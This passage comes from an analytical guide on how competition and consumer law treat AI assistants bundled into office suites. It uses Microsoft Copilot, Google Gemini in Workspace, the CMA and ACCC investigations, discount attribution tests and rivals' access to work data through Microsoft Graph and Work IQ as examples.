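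The closest European case in office software concerns Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, which the Commission treated as separate from the rest of the suite. The case ended in September 2025 with commitments from Microsoft and no finding that it had broken the law. The CMA's *Notice under Section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which opened its Microsoft investigation, cites the Commission's preliminary conclusions. The CMA says it takes Microsoft's objections to those conclusions into account when deciding how much weight to give them.

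### Practical signs

Stand-alone sales are good evidence that an item is a product, provided the version sold alone does the same job. Google offers Gemini as a separate app, but that chat app is a different item from the suggested replies under a Gmail message, even if both use the same model.

A separate price or licence shows that the supplier expected some customers to decline the AI. When Microsoft calls Copilot an optional add-on, it has a good defence against the charge that it forces Copilot on customers, but it also comes close to admitting that Copilot is a product. The lack of a separate price is weaker evidence that the AI is a feature, as the Media Player case showed.

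Cost per use is the sign most specific to AI, though no court has made it a test. A supplier that pays for every request saves money when a customer does without the item. But as models get cheaper, a summary may eventually cost too little to track, so anyone relying on this sign should use current costs.

If rivals find paying customers for the same function, the supplier cannot easily argue that there is no separate demand for it. The function must be the same, though. The millions of people who pay for ChatGPT show that there is demand for a general assistant, but they are poor evidence of demand for suggested replies to a meeting invitation. Small suppliers of office software cannot force anything on their customers, so if they also build the function in and offer no version without it, customers probably prefer it that way. The appeals court considered similar evidence in 2001. Other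 makers of operating systems also shipped browsers, but the trial judge had found that they let customers leave the browser out or remove it.

If customers can remove an item, in the strict sense used in Step 1, the supplier can clearly sell the rest without it. If they cannot, the investigator has to find out why, because the code may prevent removal or the supplier may just not offer a version without the item.

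### Four items compared

Reply suggestions in Gmail are the short answers Google offers under a message, a feature it introduced years before ChatGPT. Copilot Chat and the paid Copilot licence appear in the inventory. Microsoft's Cowork is the table's example of an agent that works across applications. The answers about demand are judgements from the public evidence, and a proper survey could change them.

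| Test or sign | Reply suggestions in Gmail | Copilot Chat | Paid Copilot licence | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate demand (1984) | Weak | Strong | Strong | Likely, but the market is new |
| Plausible benefit (1998) | Yes | Yes, though small | Yes | Yes |
| Harms against benefits (2001) | Little harm likely | Depends on how many customers rivals lose | Low risk while customers can decline it | Too early to weigh |
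| Media Player factors (2007) | Mostly one product | Mostly two products | Two products | Two products |
| Sold or offered alone | No | Has its own app | Yes, since December 2026 | Only as part of Copilot |
| Separate price or licence | No | No | Yes | Charges by use |
| Cost per use | Very low | Moderate | Higher | Highest, since one task takes many calls |
| Rivals sell the same function | A few writing tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
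| Customer can remove it | No, only switch it off | No, only switch it off | Yes | Yes, charges stop with use |
| Best reading | Feature | Product supplied free | Product | Product, or part of an assistant |

Gmail's suggested replies are the easiest of the four to classify. Grammarly and a few other firms sell tools that draft replies inside Gmail, so there is some separate demand. But most users would hardly notice whether they had a choice of supplier for a three-word reply. The result would be less certain for Gemini's newer drafting functions, which write whole messages and overlap much more with what rivals charge for.

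The paid Copilot licence is a product by nearly every criterion, but that does not make it unlawful. One European condition for unlawful tying is that customers cannot avoid the tied product. That condition is not met here, because customers can have the suite without paying for Copilot.

Copilot Chat is the hard case. It looks like a feature because it has no price and customers cannot remove it, but it answers general questions much as ChatGPT does, and people pay for ChatGPT. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that Microsoft includes Copilot Chat with the vast majority of its enterprise licences, and that this can draw users towards the paid licence and make Copilot the assistant they think of first. The provider competes with Copilot and gave no figures for how many users move to the paid licence. However, its account fits how companies usually use free versions,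 and firms seldom need a free version of a feature. Copilot Chat therefore seems more like a product supplied free.

Cowork raises a problem that did not arise in any of the cases. An agent that takes figures from a mailbox, updates a spreadsheet and books a meeting is not a feature of any single program. It might be a feature of the whole suite or of the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their agents within subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, which suggests that customers see an agent as something a good assistant can do. On that evidence, Cowork and Copilot may be one product and the suite another.

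### How repackaging changes the answer

Several signs in the table depend on whether the supplier chooses to price the AI separately, sell it alone or offer a plan without it. If the price list decides the question, a supplier can turn a product into a feature by changing that list. When Google moved Gemini into its Workspace plans, customers could no longer decline the AI, though its summaries and drafts were much the same as the week before.

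Evidence from customers is harder to manipulate, but repackaging can alter it too. Suppose a suite costs $20 per user per month, and the supplier and a rival each sell an assistant for it at $10. Of 100 organisations that use the suite, 60 take the supplier's assistant, 25 take the rival's and 15 take none. The supplier then stops selling the suite without its assistant and charges $25 for the two together. The 25 organisations that chose the rival's assistant used to pay $30 with either one. Now they pay $25 if they use the supplier's and $35 if they keep the rival's. If 20 of them still prefer the rival's assistant but value the difference at less than $10 per user per month, they will drop it.

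A survey a year later would find five organisations paying for another firm's assistant, down from 25. The supplier could present this as proof that customers see the assistant as part of the suite, even though nobody's opinion of either assistant has changed. Separate demand seems to shrink as the bundle takes customers from rivals, and if the rival closes, no evidence of that demand will remain.

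Investigators can limit the problem by using records from before the change, which are better evidence than records from after it. This is one reason the European court's choice of date is useful. Investigators can also ask customers what they would buy at the old prices, or compare organisations whose contracts moved them to the new plan early with others that stayed on the old one for another year. The supplier's internal documents may be the best source, because the supplier presumably forecast how many customers would drop a rival's assistant.

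Repackaging can also make AI look more like a product, as Microsoft's decision to sell Copilot without the suite does. Microsoft is free to change the terms again. A regulator can also err by defining functions so narrowly that it finds a specialist seller for each one, which can turn almost any feature into a product.

### Where the CMA draws the line

The CMA avoids part of this problem by defining what it regulates by function. Its May 2026 notice describes the productivity suite as software that lets people in organisations work and collaborate, including to "create, record, communicate and manage information". Any current or future Microsoft product that shares those functions is covered, and the brand names are only examples. If Microsoft renamed Copilot or sold it under another licence, it would still help people create and manage information.

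The notice describes the suite as including Copilot features in programs such as Outlook and Excel, and assistant functions in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The next paragraph leaves open how far Microsoft's AI products fall within the scope of the investigation, and says the CMA will consider this for all five activities covered, which range from the office suite to security software. The safest reading is that the CMA had decided to examine Copilot but had not yet decided where it belonged.

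The CMA's accompanying invitation to comment, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), explains that the CMA will usually consider how a firm offers its products, how customers use and reach them, and how they connect with each other. Much of this resembles the European factors, but a court in a tying case is deciding whether two things are separate, while the CMA is deciding which things to regulate together. The CMA can put two separate products into one activity, so finding Copilot within the activity would not make it a feature in a tying case.

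The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) followed on 16 October. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists the activities the CMA would designate: the productivity suite, PC operating systems, server operating systems, database software and security software. These are the same five as in May, and AI is not a separate activity. The roadmap of possible later work includes AI features in productivity tools. That wording fits the feature reading, at least for the AI inside Word or Outlook, but it does not settle the position of an agent that Microsoft sells separately and that works across several firms' programs. Microsoft objected that the proposed scope was too broad. Anyone advising on a particular item should check it against the description of the activity in the final decision, due by 13 February 2027.

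The CMA had faced a similar choice with Google. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search. The designation covered AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search by conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that under review. All three use Google's Gemini models, so the CMA cannot have distinguished them by model. AI Overviews and AI Mode are ways of using Google search, while people also use the assistant for writing, programming and other tasks that have little to do with search.

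The same line would be hard to draw for Microsoft, because office suites are for tasks like writing memos, which are outside the usual purpose of a search engine. A general assistant can therefore consistently be treated as separate from search but part of office software. The May notice reflects this by covering both the Copilot app and the buttons in Word.

The anonymous provider of AI services wants the CMA to go further and ignore whether users reach the AI in Word, in the Copilot app or without any screen. It proposes that the scope cover Microsoft's AI if it performs functions equivalent to those of the suite or uses an organisation's work context. The provider warns that otherwise the description of the scope will soon be out of date and hard to enforce.

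The argument is persuasive for agents. Someone might start a task in Outlook, approve a step on a phone and find the finished document in a shared folder the next morning. A rule about AI "in Outlook" would cover only the start, and Microsoft could avoid even that by moving a button. But the work-context condition is too broad. An AI tool that scans mail for viruses or sorts old files for deletion also uses an organisation's emails or files, and it doesn't compete with an office suite or an assistant. Requiring both conditions would be too narrow, since Copilot Chat can draft a report without seeing the mailbox. The functional condition is probably enough for deciding scope, and access to work context fits better in Step 4, which considers what rivals need.

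### Whether the label should decide the case

Davies and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, both discuss Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp. The Italian competition authority opened an investigation into it in July 2025. WhatsApp users could ignore the assistant but could not remove its button or take it out of the search bar.

Davies thinks Meta AI is a distinct product because OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral offer assistants that do almost the same things, and some people pay for them. In his view, this "clearly demonstrates" separate demand. His view of Google's AI Overviews depends on what they do. He has little concern about an overview that only rearranges search results, such as a meal plan with links to the recipes. But if an overview answers the question so fully that readers no longer visit the news sites, he thinks Google has entered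 the market for news.

His distinction applies well to email. A Gmail summary that helps someone find the right message in a thread rearranges what the email program already holds. An assistant that researches a supplier on the web and drafts a contract does a job the customer might otherwise have paid another firm to do. Davies also points out that one AI feature can compete in several markets, since the same tool may proofread text and summarise the news. Calling all of "the AI in Gmail" a product, or all of it a feature, may therefore be wrong for some of its uses.

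However, he infers separate demand rather quickly from the existence of rival products. Paid subscriptions to ChatGPT show that people want a capable assistant, but not that many WhatsApp users want to choose who supplies the small one in their search bar. The argument is stronger for office software, where the buyer is an organisation that compares assistants and signs a contract for one.

ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* starts from the same four conditions and focuses mainly on the last. ICLE accepts that the Italian authority has a well-developed legal framework for tying, but argues that nobody can presume Meta's position in messaging will bring success in AI. In ICLE's view, the authority would have to show that preinstallation gives Meta an advantage rivals cannot offset with other distribution, better quality or new ideas. ICLE points to rapid entry, continued investment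 in new AI firms and network effects that it considers weaker than those of earlier platforms. It adds that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies can simply extend their dominance into AI.

This evidence comes mostly from assistants for the general public. A person can install ChatGPT on a phone in a minute, whichever assistant WhatsApp includes. An employee may need an administrator's permission to connect another assistant to the company's mail, and the employer may refuse to pay for a second one. ICLE is right that harm needs proof, but its reasons for optimism are weaker in offices. The WhatsApp dispute also supports caution about generalising. ICLE distinguishes small firms on WhatsApp that have no distribution of their own from ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which have other ways to reach users. Microsoft was an outsider on WhatsApp,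 but in office software it owns the suite that outsiders want to reach.

Davies and ICLE disagree less about whether the AI is a product or a feature than about what usually follows from that label. Davies cites the EU's highest court in *Google Shopping*, which ruled that conduct improving a product can still be abusive if it departs from competition on the merits and can exclude rivals. ICLE does not claim that improvements are automatically legal, and both accept that a separate product is not automatically illegal.

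The old cases support this. Hyde persuaded the Supreme Court that surgery and anaesthesia were two products, but he still lost. In 2001 an appeals court set aside the US government's tying verdict against Microsoft over its browser. The court still held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by, among other things, mixing the browser's code with that of Windows and leaving the browser out of the tool for removing programs. It reached that result without deciding whether Windows and the browser were one product or two.

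Which side a label favours can depend on the rule being applied. In a tying case Microsoft would benefit if Copilot were a feature, but in the CMA's investigation it might prefer Copilot to be a separate, optional product outside the regulated activity. ICLE describes a similar effect under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. AI that a platform builds into a regulated service comes under those rules, while a stand-alone assistant may escape them however large it grows. Rivals have the opposite incentives. The anonymous provider asks the CMA to assess Microsoft's software and AI as "a single, integrated ecosystem" and also complains that Microsoft ties them together. These positions are compatible because regulation and tying law use different tests, so an investigator should ask which rule a label is for before accepting it.

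The label should decide which claims are available. If the AI is a feature, a tying claim fails, but a seller of rival email programs may still complain that it cannot get a comparable model, and a firm that makes AI assistants may complain that the suite blocks its access to mail. If the AI is a product, the investigator still has to find out whether customers can avoid it and whether rivals are losing business for reasons other than quality. For borderline items such as Copilot Chat, it makes sense to work through the later steps under both labels. If the results match, the investigator doesn't need to settle the label. If they differ, the case probably depends on tying, and the evidence most worth pursuing is what customers bought, and at what price, before the supplier combined the AI with the suite.

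## Step 3: Work out the price of the AI inside the subscription

Until January 2025, a business that used Google Workspace could see the price of its AI on the bill, because Gemini was a separate item. Google then included Gemini in the Workspace subscription. To work out the price now, an investigator needs three figures. The stand-alone price is what customers pay for the AI when they buy it separately. The incremental price is how much the subscription price rises when the supplier adds the AI. The cost to serve is what the supplier spends on one more user, mainly on model calls.

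The gap between the stand-alone price and the incremental price is the discount customers get for taking the AI with the suite. The discount is good for customers who wanted both, but it is a problem for firms that sell only an assistant, because they have no suite on which to earn the money back. Whether they can match it depends on the cost to serve, so a low incremental price is hard to interpret without an estimate of that cost.

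### Two price rises in January 2025

In *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business* (Dischler, 2025), Google described a customer on the Business Standard plan who also bought the Gemini Business add-on. That customer had paid $32 per user per month, $12 for the plan and $20 for the add-on, and would now pay $14. A customer who had never bought the add-on would pay $2 more than before.

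The prices of other plans rose by different amounts. 9to5Google's *Google fully details 2025 Workspace price increase* lists annual-contract prices rising from $6 to $7 for Business Starter and from $18 to $22 for Business Plus. The increases were 17% on the two cheaper plans and 22% on the most expensive. Google may therefore have based them more on the old prices than on the cost of the AI in each plan.

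In the second example, Microsoft (2025) raised its US household plans by $3 a month when it added Copilot. Neowin's *Microsoft raises Microsoft 365 Personal and Home prices as it adds Copilot* lists annual price increases from $69.99 to $99.99 for Personal and from $99.99 to $129.99 for Family, so annual subscribers paid an extra $2.50 a month.

The nearest stand-alone product was Copilot Pro, which cost $20 a month, but Microsoft sold it to heavy users, while Personal and Family subscribers got a monthly allowance of AI credits. Licensing School's *Copilot and Microsoft 365 Personal and Family* (2025) put the allowance at 60 credits, with one credit enough for a summary of a Word document. Only the owner of a Family plan, which covers up to six people, could use Copilot.

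| US list price per month, January 2025 | Workspace Business Standard (annual contract) | Microsoft 365 Personal (paid monthly) |
|---|---|---|
| Suite without the AI | $12.00 | $6.99 |
| AI bought separately | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Total for the two bought separately | $32.00 | $26.99 |
| Suite with the AI included | $14.00 | $9.99 |
| Discount | $18.00 | $17.00 |
| Incremental price | $2.00 | $3.00 |

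The incremental price is the price of the AI only if nothing else in the subscription changed. Microsoft said its increase reflected benefits it had added over 12 years, which would make part of the $3 an overdue rise for the suite. But according to Microsoft, the Classic plans, which lack Copilot, kept the old price and still included the security software, video editor and cloud storage. The extra $3 must therefore have paid for Copilot, the Designer image tool and whatever Microsoft adds later.

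Google offered no such plan, so nobody outside the company can run the same check. If Google would have raised Business Standard to $13 without the AI, the AI accounts for only $1 of the increase. Large organisations also negotiate their prices, so an investigator would want their contracts rather than the price list.

Stand-alone prices can disappear, as they did for Google's add-ons. In October 2025, Microsoft stopped selling Copilot Pro and introduced a more expensive household plan, Microsoft 365 Premium (Microsoft, 2025). It set 1 August 2026 as the end of support for remaining Copilot Pro subscribers. Microsoft also raised the usage limits on some Copilot features in Personal and Family in the October announcement, so the same $3 now buys more AI than it did at first.

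### The discount attribution test

The standard antitrust test for a discount on a bundle is to subtract the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition, here the AI, and compare the result with the supplier's cost of providing that product. If the resulting price is below cost, even a rival as efficient as the supplier would lose money by matching it. A US appeals court adopted this discount attribution test in 2007 in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*, a dispute about discounts on hospital services. Not every US court uses it. The European Commission described a similar comparison in its 2009 guidance on dominant firms.

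For Business Standard, the discount is $18. Taking all of it off the $20 add-on leaves $2, which is the incremental price again. This is no coincidence:

AI price − (suite price + AI price − bundle price) = bundle price − suite price

The stand-alone price of the AI cancels out, so the result depends on the price of the suite without the AI. A supplier cannot pass or fail the test by changing the price of an add-on that few people buy, and it matters little that Copilot Pro was a poor match for the household version.

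The other half of the test is cost. Google and Microsoft do not publish their model costs per user, so the range here is based on the earlier example of an employee who summarises 20 email threads a day. At mid-2023 prices, the model calls cost $21 a year, or $1.76 a month. Five summaries a day would cost $0.44 a month. If the assistant had to search several files first, and each of the 20 requests therefore took four calls of the same size, the cost would be $7.04 a month. In a real case, the supplier's records would replace these figures.

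| Use of the assistant | Model cost per user per month | Left from $2 | Left after a further $1 for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 summaries a day | $0.44 | $1.56 | $0.56 |
| 20 summaries a day | $1.76 | $0.24 | −$0.76 |
| 20 requests a day, four calls each | $7.04 | −$5.04 | −$6.04 |

An equally efficient rival could match the $2 price for light users but would lose about $5 a month on each heavy user. The result for the middle row depends on which costs count. The court in *PeaceHealth* used average variable cost, which covers model calls but generally leaves out development costs. The Commission uses long-run average incremental cost, which includes them. With the assumed $1 for development, Google would pass the American test but fail the European one.

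It also matters whether a customer can decline the AI for everyone or only for some staff. Suppose 25 of a company's 100 employees are heavy users and the other 75 don't use the assistant. If the company could move all 100 back to the $12 plan, it would save $200 a month, enough to pay a rival $8 for each of the 25, which covers the $7.04. If it could move only the 25, it would save $50, or $2 each, and the rival could not match the offer.

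The answer depends most on the assumption that customers can still buy the $12 plan, which Google no longer sells. A customer who turns Gemini down today saves nothing, so a rival has to match a price of zero, and any rival with costs above zero can't cover them at that price, however much customers use the product. An investigator should report both results. The $2 figure measures how generous Google's offer was compared with its old prices, and the zero figure reflects the choice customers face now. One way to make the saving positive again is to require a price gap between versions with and without the extra product, as in the Teams commitments (Step 7).

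Household subscribers to Microsoft 365 fall on both sides of this line. An existing annual subscriber who could move to Classic would save $2.50 a month, or about 4.2 cents for each of the 60 monthly credits. In the example, a thread summary costs half a cent and a four-call request costs about two cents, so Microsoft passes the test comfortably for text. A credit spent on making an image might cost more, however, and the limits have since changed. New subscribers cannot buy Classic, so the price to match for them is zero.

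The complaint about price is weakest for Microsoft's business customers. According to Thurrott's *Google Adds AI to All Workspace Plans with Small Price Hike*, Microsoft 365 Copilot still cost $30 on top of the suite in January 2025. With no discount to attribute, a rival could charge the full $30 and have almost $23 left after model costs, even for the heavy user.

Failing the test is a reason to keep investigating, but it does not prove harm. Part of a discount may come from real savings, since one contract and one support desk cost less than two, and those savings make the supplier more likely to fail the test. A rival with a better assistant may also not need to match the price. The test is useful for assessing the effect on firms that sell only an assistant. It is much less relevant to competition between Google and Microsoft, because each can respond to the other's bundle with its own.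 Step 5 considers whether a supplier would gain by pricing out the firms that sell only an assistant.

### What a low incremental price can mean

Google cut the price of its AI from $20 to $2 in a day, but its running costs cannot have fallen by 90% that quickly. Either the add-on had carried a large margin, or Google expected the average user to make few requests, or it was prepared to lose money for a while, and the public prices are consistent with all three explanations.

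The innocent explanation for including AI in the subscription is that it has become cheap to provide. If so, its cost averaged over all subscribers, including those who never use it, should be well below the incremental price and remain so as use grows. This may already be true of thread summaries, but it probably isn't true of an agent that makes dozens of model calls for one task.

A low price can also be a subsidy to win users whom the supplier hopes to charge later. Copilot Chat, free in the Office applications from September 2025, may be an example. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 is paywalling most of Copilot in Office apps* (2026) reported that business users without a paid Copilot licence would lose it in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on 15 April 2026, but keep it in Outlook and the separate Copilot app. Microsoft may have planned the seven free months as a trial offer, or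 it may have found free use too expensive. The best evidence would be the forecasts it made before the launch.

The third possibility is that people who never use the AI pay for it. Crouse (2025), in *Google Workspace Plans See Price Hike as Gemini AI Expands*, noted that Google was replacing add-ons of $20 or $30 with a price increase of a few dollars on every business plan. Among 100 Business Standard users, Google used to collect $20 from each one who had the cheaper add-on. It now collects an extra $2 from each of the 100, so its revenue goes up if fewer than ten had bought the add-on.

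They were probably fewer than ten. Dischler wrote that Workspace had served more than 10 million businesses and that more than 100,000 customers had taken up generative AI in the past year, which is about 1%. A company with 50,000 staff counts once in each total, so the share of users could have been much higher. Even so, most organisations that paid the increase had apparently not chosen the AI when it was optional.

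This can hurt buyers even if the supplier passes the discount attribution test. An organisation that prefers another firm's assistant pays for that one and still pays towards Gemini. Charging everyone the same price can also make everyone else subsidise heavy users, so an investigator needs the distribution of use as well as the average.

### The consumer cases against Microsoft

Microsoft's household price rise has led to one lawsuit and two official investigations, all concerning what Microsoft told its subscribers. None of the authorities alleges in these cases that Microsoft shut out a rival, and each could win without identifying a competitor that lost customers. The CMA's investigation into strategic market status is a separate case under competition rules.

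The Australian case is the furthest advanced. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer and competition law, sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft misled about 2.7 million household subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. Australia got Copilot early, on 31 October 2024. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

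The ACCC bases its case on two emails and a blog post, which it alleges led subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers had a third option, the Classic plan, but could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC says Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one.

If all 2.7 million customers had paid the extra A$40 or A$50 for one year, the total would be between A$108 million and A$135 million. The ACCC wants penalties, redress for consumers and court orders on future conduct. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

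Microsoft apologised within about ten days. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quotes the company's statement that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the version without AI. Microsoft emailed subscribers about the cheaper plans and offered refunds to eligible people who switched.

Microsoft has been less apologetic in court. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a law firm's account of the defence, reports that Microsoft admits the price rises and accepts that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary plan for people who had already started to cancel. It also points out that its emails told people how to manage their subscriptions and that a January 2025 blog post did mention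 Classic.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary reader. That seems right on the facts both sides accept. A person who wants to keep Word has no obvious reason to look for a lower price by pressing "cancel", and a blog post is a poor substitute for a line in the renewal email. By July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence, but the court had not ruled.

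The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation on 26 June 2026 into two Microsoft companies, one Irish and one Italian. It has made no findings yet, but it suspects that Microsoft gave out the information in fragments, did not make it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, and moved people to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive" practice, meaning one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. Calatayud reports in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* that Microsoft says it is committed to complying with Italian consumer law and will cooperate.

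In Britain, the CMA opened its consumer case on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, subscribers got Copilot free from January 2025 for the rest of their current term, and then Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the annual price of Personal as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic.

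The CMA is examining whether Microsoft gave customers the key facts, including that £25 difference, before they renewed. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law. Board Stewardship's *Microsoft Faces CMA Investigation Over Customer Information On 365 Plans* reports only that Microsoft was reviewing the issues the regulator had raised. The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft* (2026), schedules evidence gathering until December and an update by the end of the year. It states that readers should not assume Microsoft broke the law.

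Gelling (2025) writes in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* that New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint from the charity Consumer NZ about the same practice.

### What the Classic plan shows about separability

The Classic plan is useful evidence for Step 2, whatever the courts decide about the emails. It shows that Microsoft can supply Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook without Copilot, bill for them separately and keep them running, so Microsoft could hardly argue that Copilot is technically inseparable from the household suite.

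Microsoft makes a subtler argument in Australia where, according to Maddocks, it denies that Copilot is a discrete AI product and calls it "an umbrella brand for generative AI apps and features". The inventory in Step 1 partly supports this. But Microsoft gave the two versions different names, priced them A$50 a year apart, and described one of them in its November statement as having no AI. If it can separate the AI from the rest of the subscription when setting prices, it can presumably do so for other purposes.

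The legal tests require evidence that customers want the two products separately, and the fact that the products can be separated does not show this. The important figure is how many people chose Classic once they knew about it. Classic is a better test of demand than the version of Windows without a media player, because Classic subscribers save money, while that version cost the same as the full one. Still, low take-up would be hard to interpret. For months, subscribers could easily have missed the plan. Microsoft also describes it as static and temporary, and Office Watch mentions reports of Classic customers being moved to a more expensive plan at renewal, so some people may have rejected Classic for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

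The refund offer of November 2025 avoids part of this problem. Microsoft wrote to Australian subscribers, told them about the cheaper plan and offered to refund the difference. The share who accepted would be a rough minimum for the share who did not think Copilot was worth A$40 or A$50 a year, since some who felt the same way would not have replied. Microsoft has that figure, and a regulator could ask for it. The regulator could also ask how many of those people then paid for another firm's assistant, which would be better evidence of separate demand than the refunds alone.

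Evidence from households applies only partly to offices. Organisations could always buy Microsoft's suite without the paid Copilot licence, so they did not need a Classic plan. Their administrators also read renewal terms more closely than most families do.

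## Step 4: Check what rivals need and whether they can get it

A rival that can match the price of a bundled assistant may still lose if its product cannot read the customer's email or if employees never come across it. An investigator therefore has to find out what rivals need to compete and who controls it.

A downstream rival may sell an assistant that works on top of another firm's suite, a single application for a job such as writing or taking notes, or a whole suite, as Google and Zoho do. All of them need a capable model, the work context (an organisation's emails, files, meetings, permissions and contacts), a place on the user's screen and a way to reach buyers. The table compares their positions when the customer uses Microsoft 365.

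| Need | Assistant on top of the suite | Single application | Whole rival suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Several independent suppliers | Several independent suppliers | Makes its own or buys one |
| Work context | Microsoft controls most of it | Holds some itself, such as meeting recordings; Microsoft controls the rest | Holds it once the customer has moved, but needs the old mail and files |
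| Place on the screen | Own app or browser tab; Microsoft controls the panels and buttons in Office | Own window, or an add-in on Microsoft's terms | Own programs |
| Route to the buyer | Own sales staff and employees who sign up; an administrator must allow the connection | Much the same | Must persuade the whole organisation to switch |

Among rivals, AI assistants depend most on Microsoft. A rival suite needs little from Microsoft day to day, but it must overcome all the barriers to switching described at the start.

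### What an assistant reads through Microsoft Graph

Microsoft Graph, which is much older than Copilot, is the API that programs use to read and change data in Microsoft 365. Suppose an employee asks an outside assistant what her firm promised a client about delivery dates. She has already signed in through Entra, and she or an administrator has agreed to a list of permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. The assistant sends requests to addresses that each stand for one type of data. For example, Microsoft's technical documentation lists one path that returns the user's emails, another that creates a calendar event, and a third that returns the messages in a particular Teams chat. Graph also has a search function. When the assistant acts for the employee this way, it can open only what she could open herself.

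A search returns many messages. The assistant has to find the right search terms, open the likely threads, follow a link to a contract stored elsewhere and detect that a later email changed the date. Even an assistant with an excellent model will give poor answers if it searches badly.

A rival can improve the search by copying the organisation's mail and files to its own servers in advance and indexing them. This costs money and worries security staff. Microsoft promotes its Copilot Chat API to developers by saying it spares them a "data export and indexing pipeline that can incur significant costs".

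### What Work IQ adds

Microsoft built a layer called Work IQ over this data for Copilot. According to Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025), it draws on emails, files, meetings and chats, and on each user's habits and working relationships. For the question about delivery dates, it might start with one colleague's messages because she handles most of the client's correspondence.

Microsoft now offers Work IQ to outside developers as well. Microsoft's *Work IQ overview* lists four components:

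- Tools lets an agent read and change mail, calendars, files, contacts, chats and sites, using ten general commands such as "fetch" and "create".
- Context finds the relevant material and hands it over, so that the outside firm's own model can write the answer.
- Chat returns a finished answer of the quality Copilot would give.
- Workspaces gives an agent somewhere to keep its notes and drafts during a long task, inside the customer's own Microsoft 365 account.

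Six of the ten commands in Tools work through Graph, so they mostly give outsiders familiar data in a more convenient form. Context is more useful to a rival because it replaces the searching and indexing that an outsider does worst. A firm that uses Chat to pass on Copilot's answers saves a lot of work, but it will struggle to persuade anyone that its assistant is better than Copilot.

### Which routes require a Copilot licence

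In April 2026, an organisation that wanted to use Work IQ with another firm's agent also had to buy Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard from Anthropic that lets an AI program find and use outside data and tools.) In early June, Microsoft still required a licence for developers who connected an agent through its Foundry platform, and for every employee who used that agent. This tied Work IQ to Copilot and hurt firms whose assistants compete with Copilot.

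Microsoft then dropped the condition. On 2 June, it announced in *Work IQ* (2026) that the API would become generally available on 16 June and that customers would pay by use, without needing a Copilot licence. Licensing School's *Work IQ FAQs* (2026) described the same terms in July. An administrator has to switch on billing before anyone can use the API.

Two outside firms give instructions that do not fully match Microsoft's overview. Guru, which sells an assistant for searching internal documents, tells customers in its guide *Connecting Microsoft Work IQ MCP to Knowledge Agents* that their requests will fail without a Copilot licence, though the guide may describe the old terms. TrueFoundry, which sells software for connecting AI agents to data, mentions the new billing but still lists a Copilot licence as a requirement for each person who uses "ask", the command that passes a question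 to Copilot. Microsoft's overview makes no such exception. An investigator could settle this in an afternoon by trying all ten commands from an account without a licence.

### What access costs

Microsoft (2026) charges 0.1 Copilot Credits for each call to Tools and sells credits at $0.01 each to pay-as-you-go customers, so a thousand calls cost a dollar. If an employee makes 20 requests a day and the assistant needs ten calls for each, that is 44,000 calls over 220 working days, or $44 a year ($3.67 a month). An agent that made ten times as many calls would cost $36.67 a month, more than the $30 Copilot licence. The charge for Context and Chat varies with the difficulty of the request, so a rival that uses them cannot easily tell a customer what the total bill will be.

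Customers with a Copilot licence pay these charges on top of the licence when their staff use Work IQ through another firm's agent, but not when they use it through Copilot.

A plausible reason for the difference is that Context and Chat use Microsoft's computing power, and Copilot customers have already paid for theirs. Microsoft also charges by use for its own Cowork agent. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the same request costs Microsoft when it comes from Copilot, which only Microsoft knows. A rival can also keep using Graph directly, without paying for Work IQ, if it accepts the weaker search.

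### The AI provider's complaint

The day after Microsoft's announcement, the anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA about access to work context. The provider, an interested party, claims that Microsoft gives Copilot better access than it gives outsiders, and that a customer may have to buy Copilot to get good results from another assistant.

Judging by Microsoft's own documentation, the provider's claim about the licence was correct when written but out of date within two weeks. Anyone citing the complaint in a current case needs to separate the provider's technical points from the licence condition, which Microsoft says it has ended.

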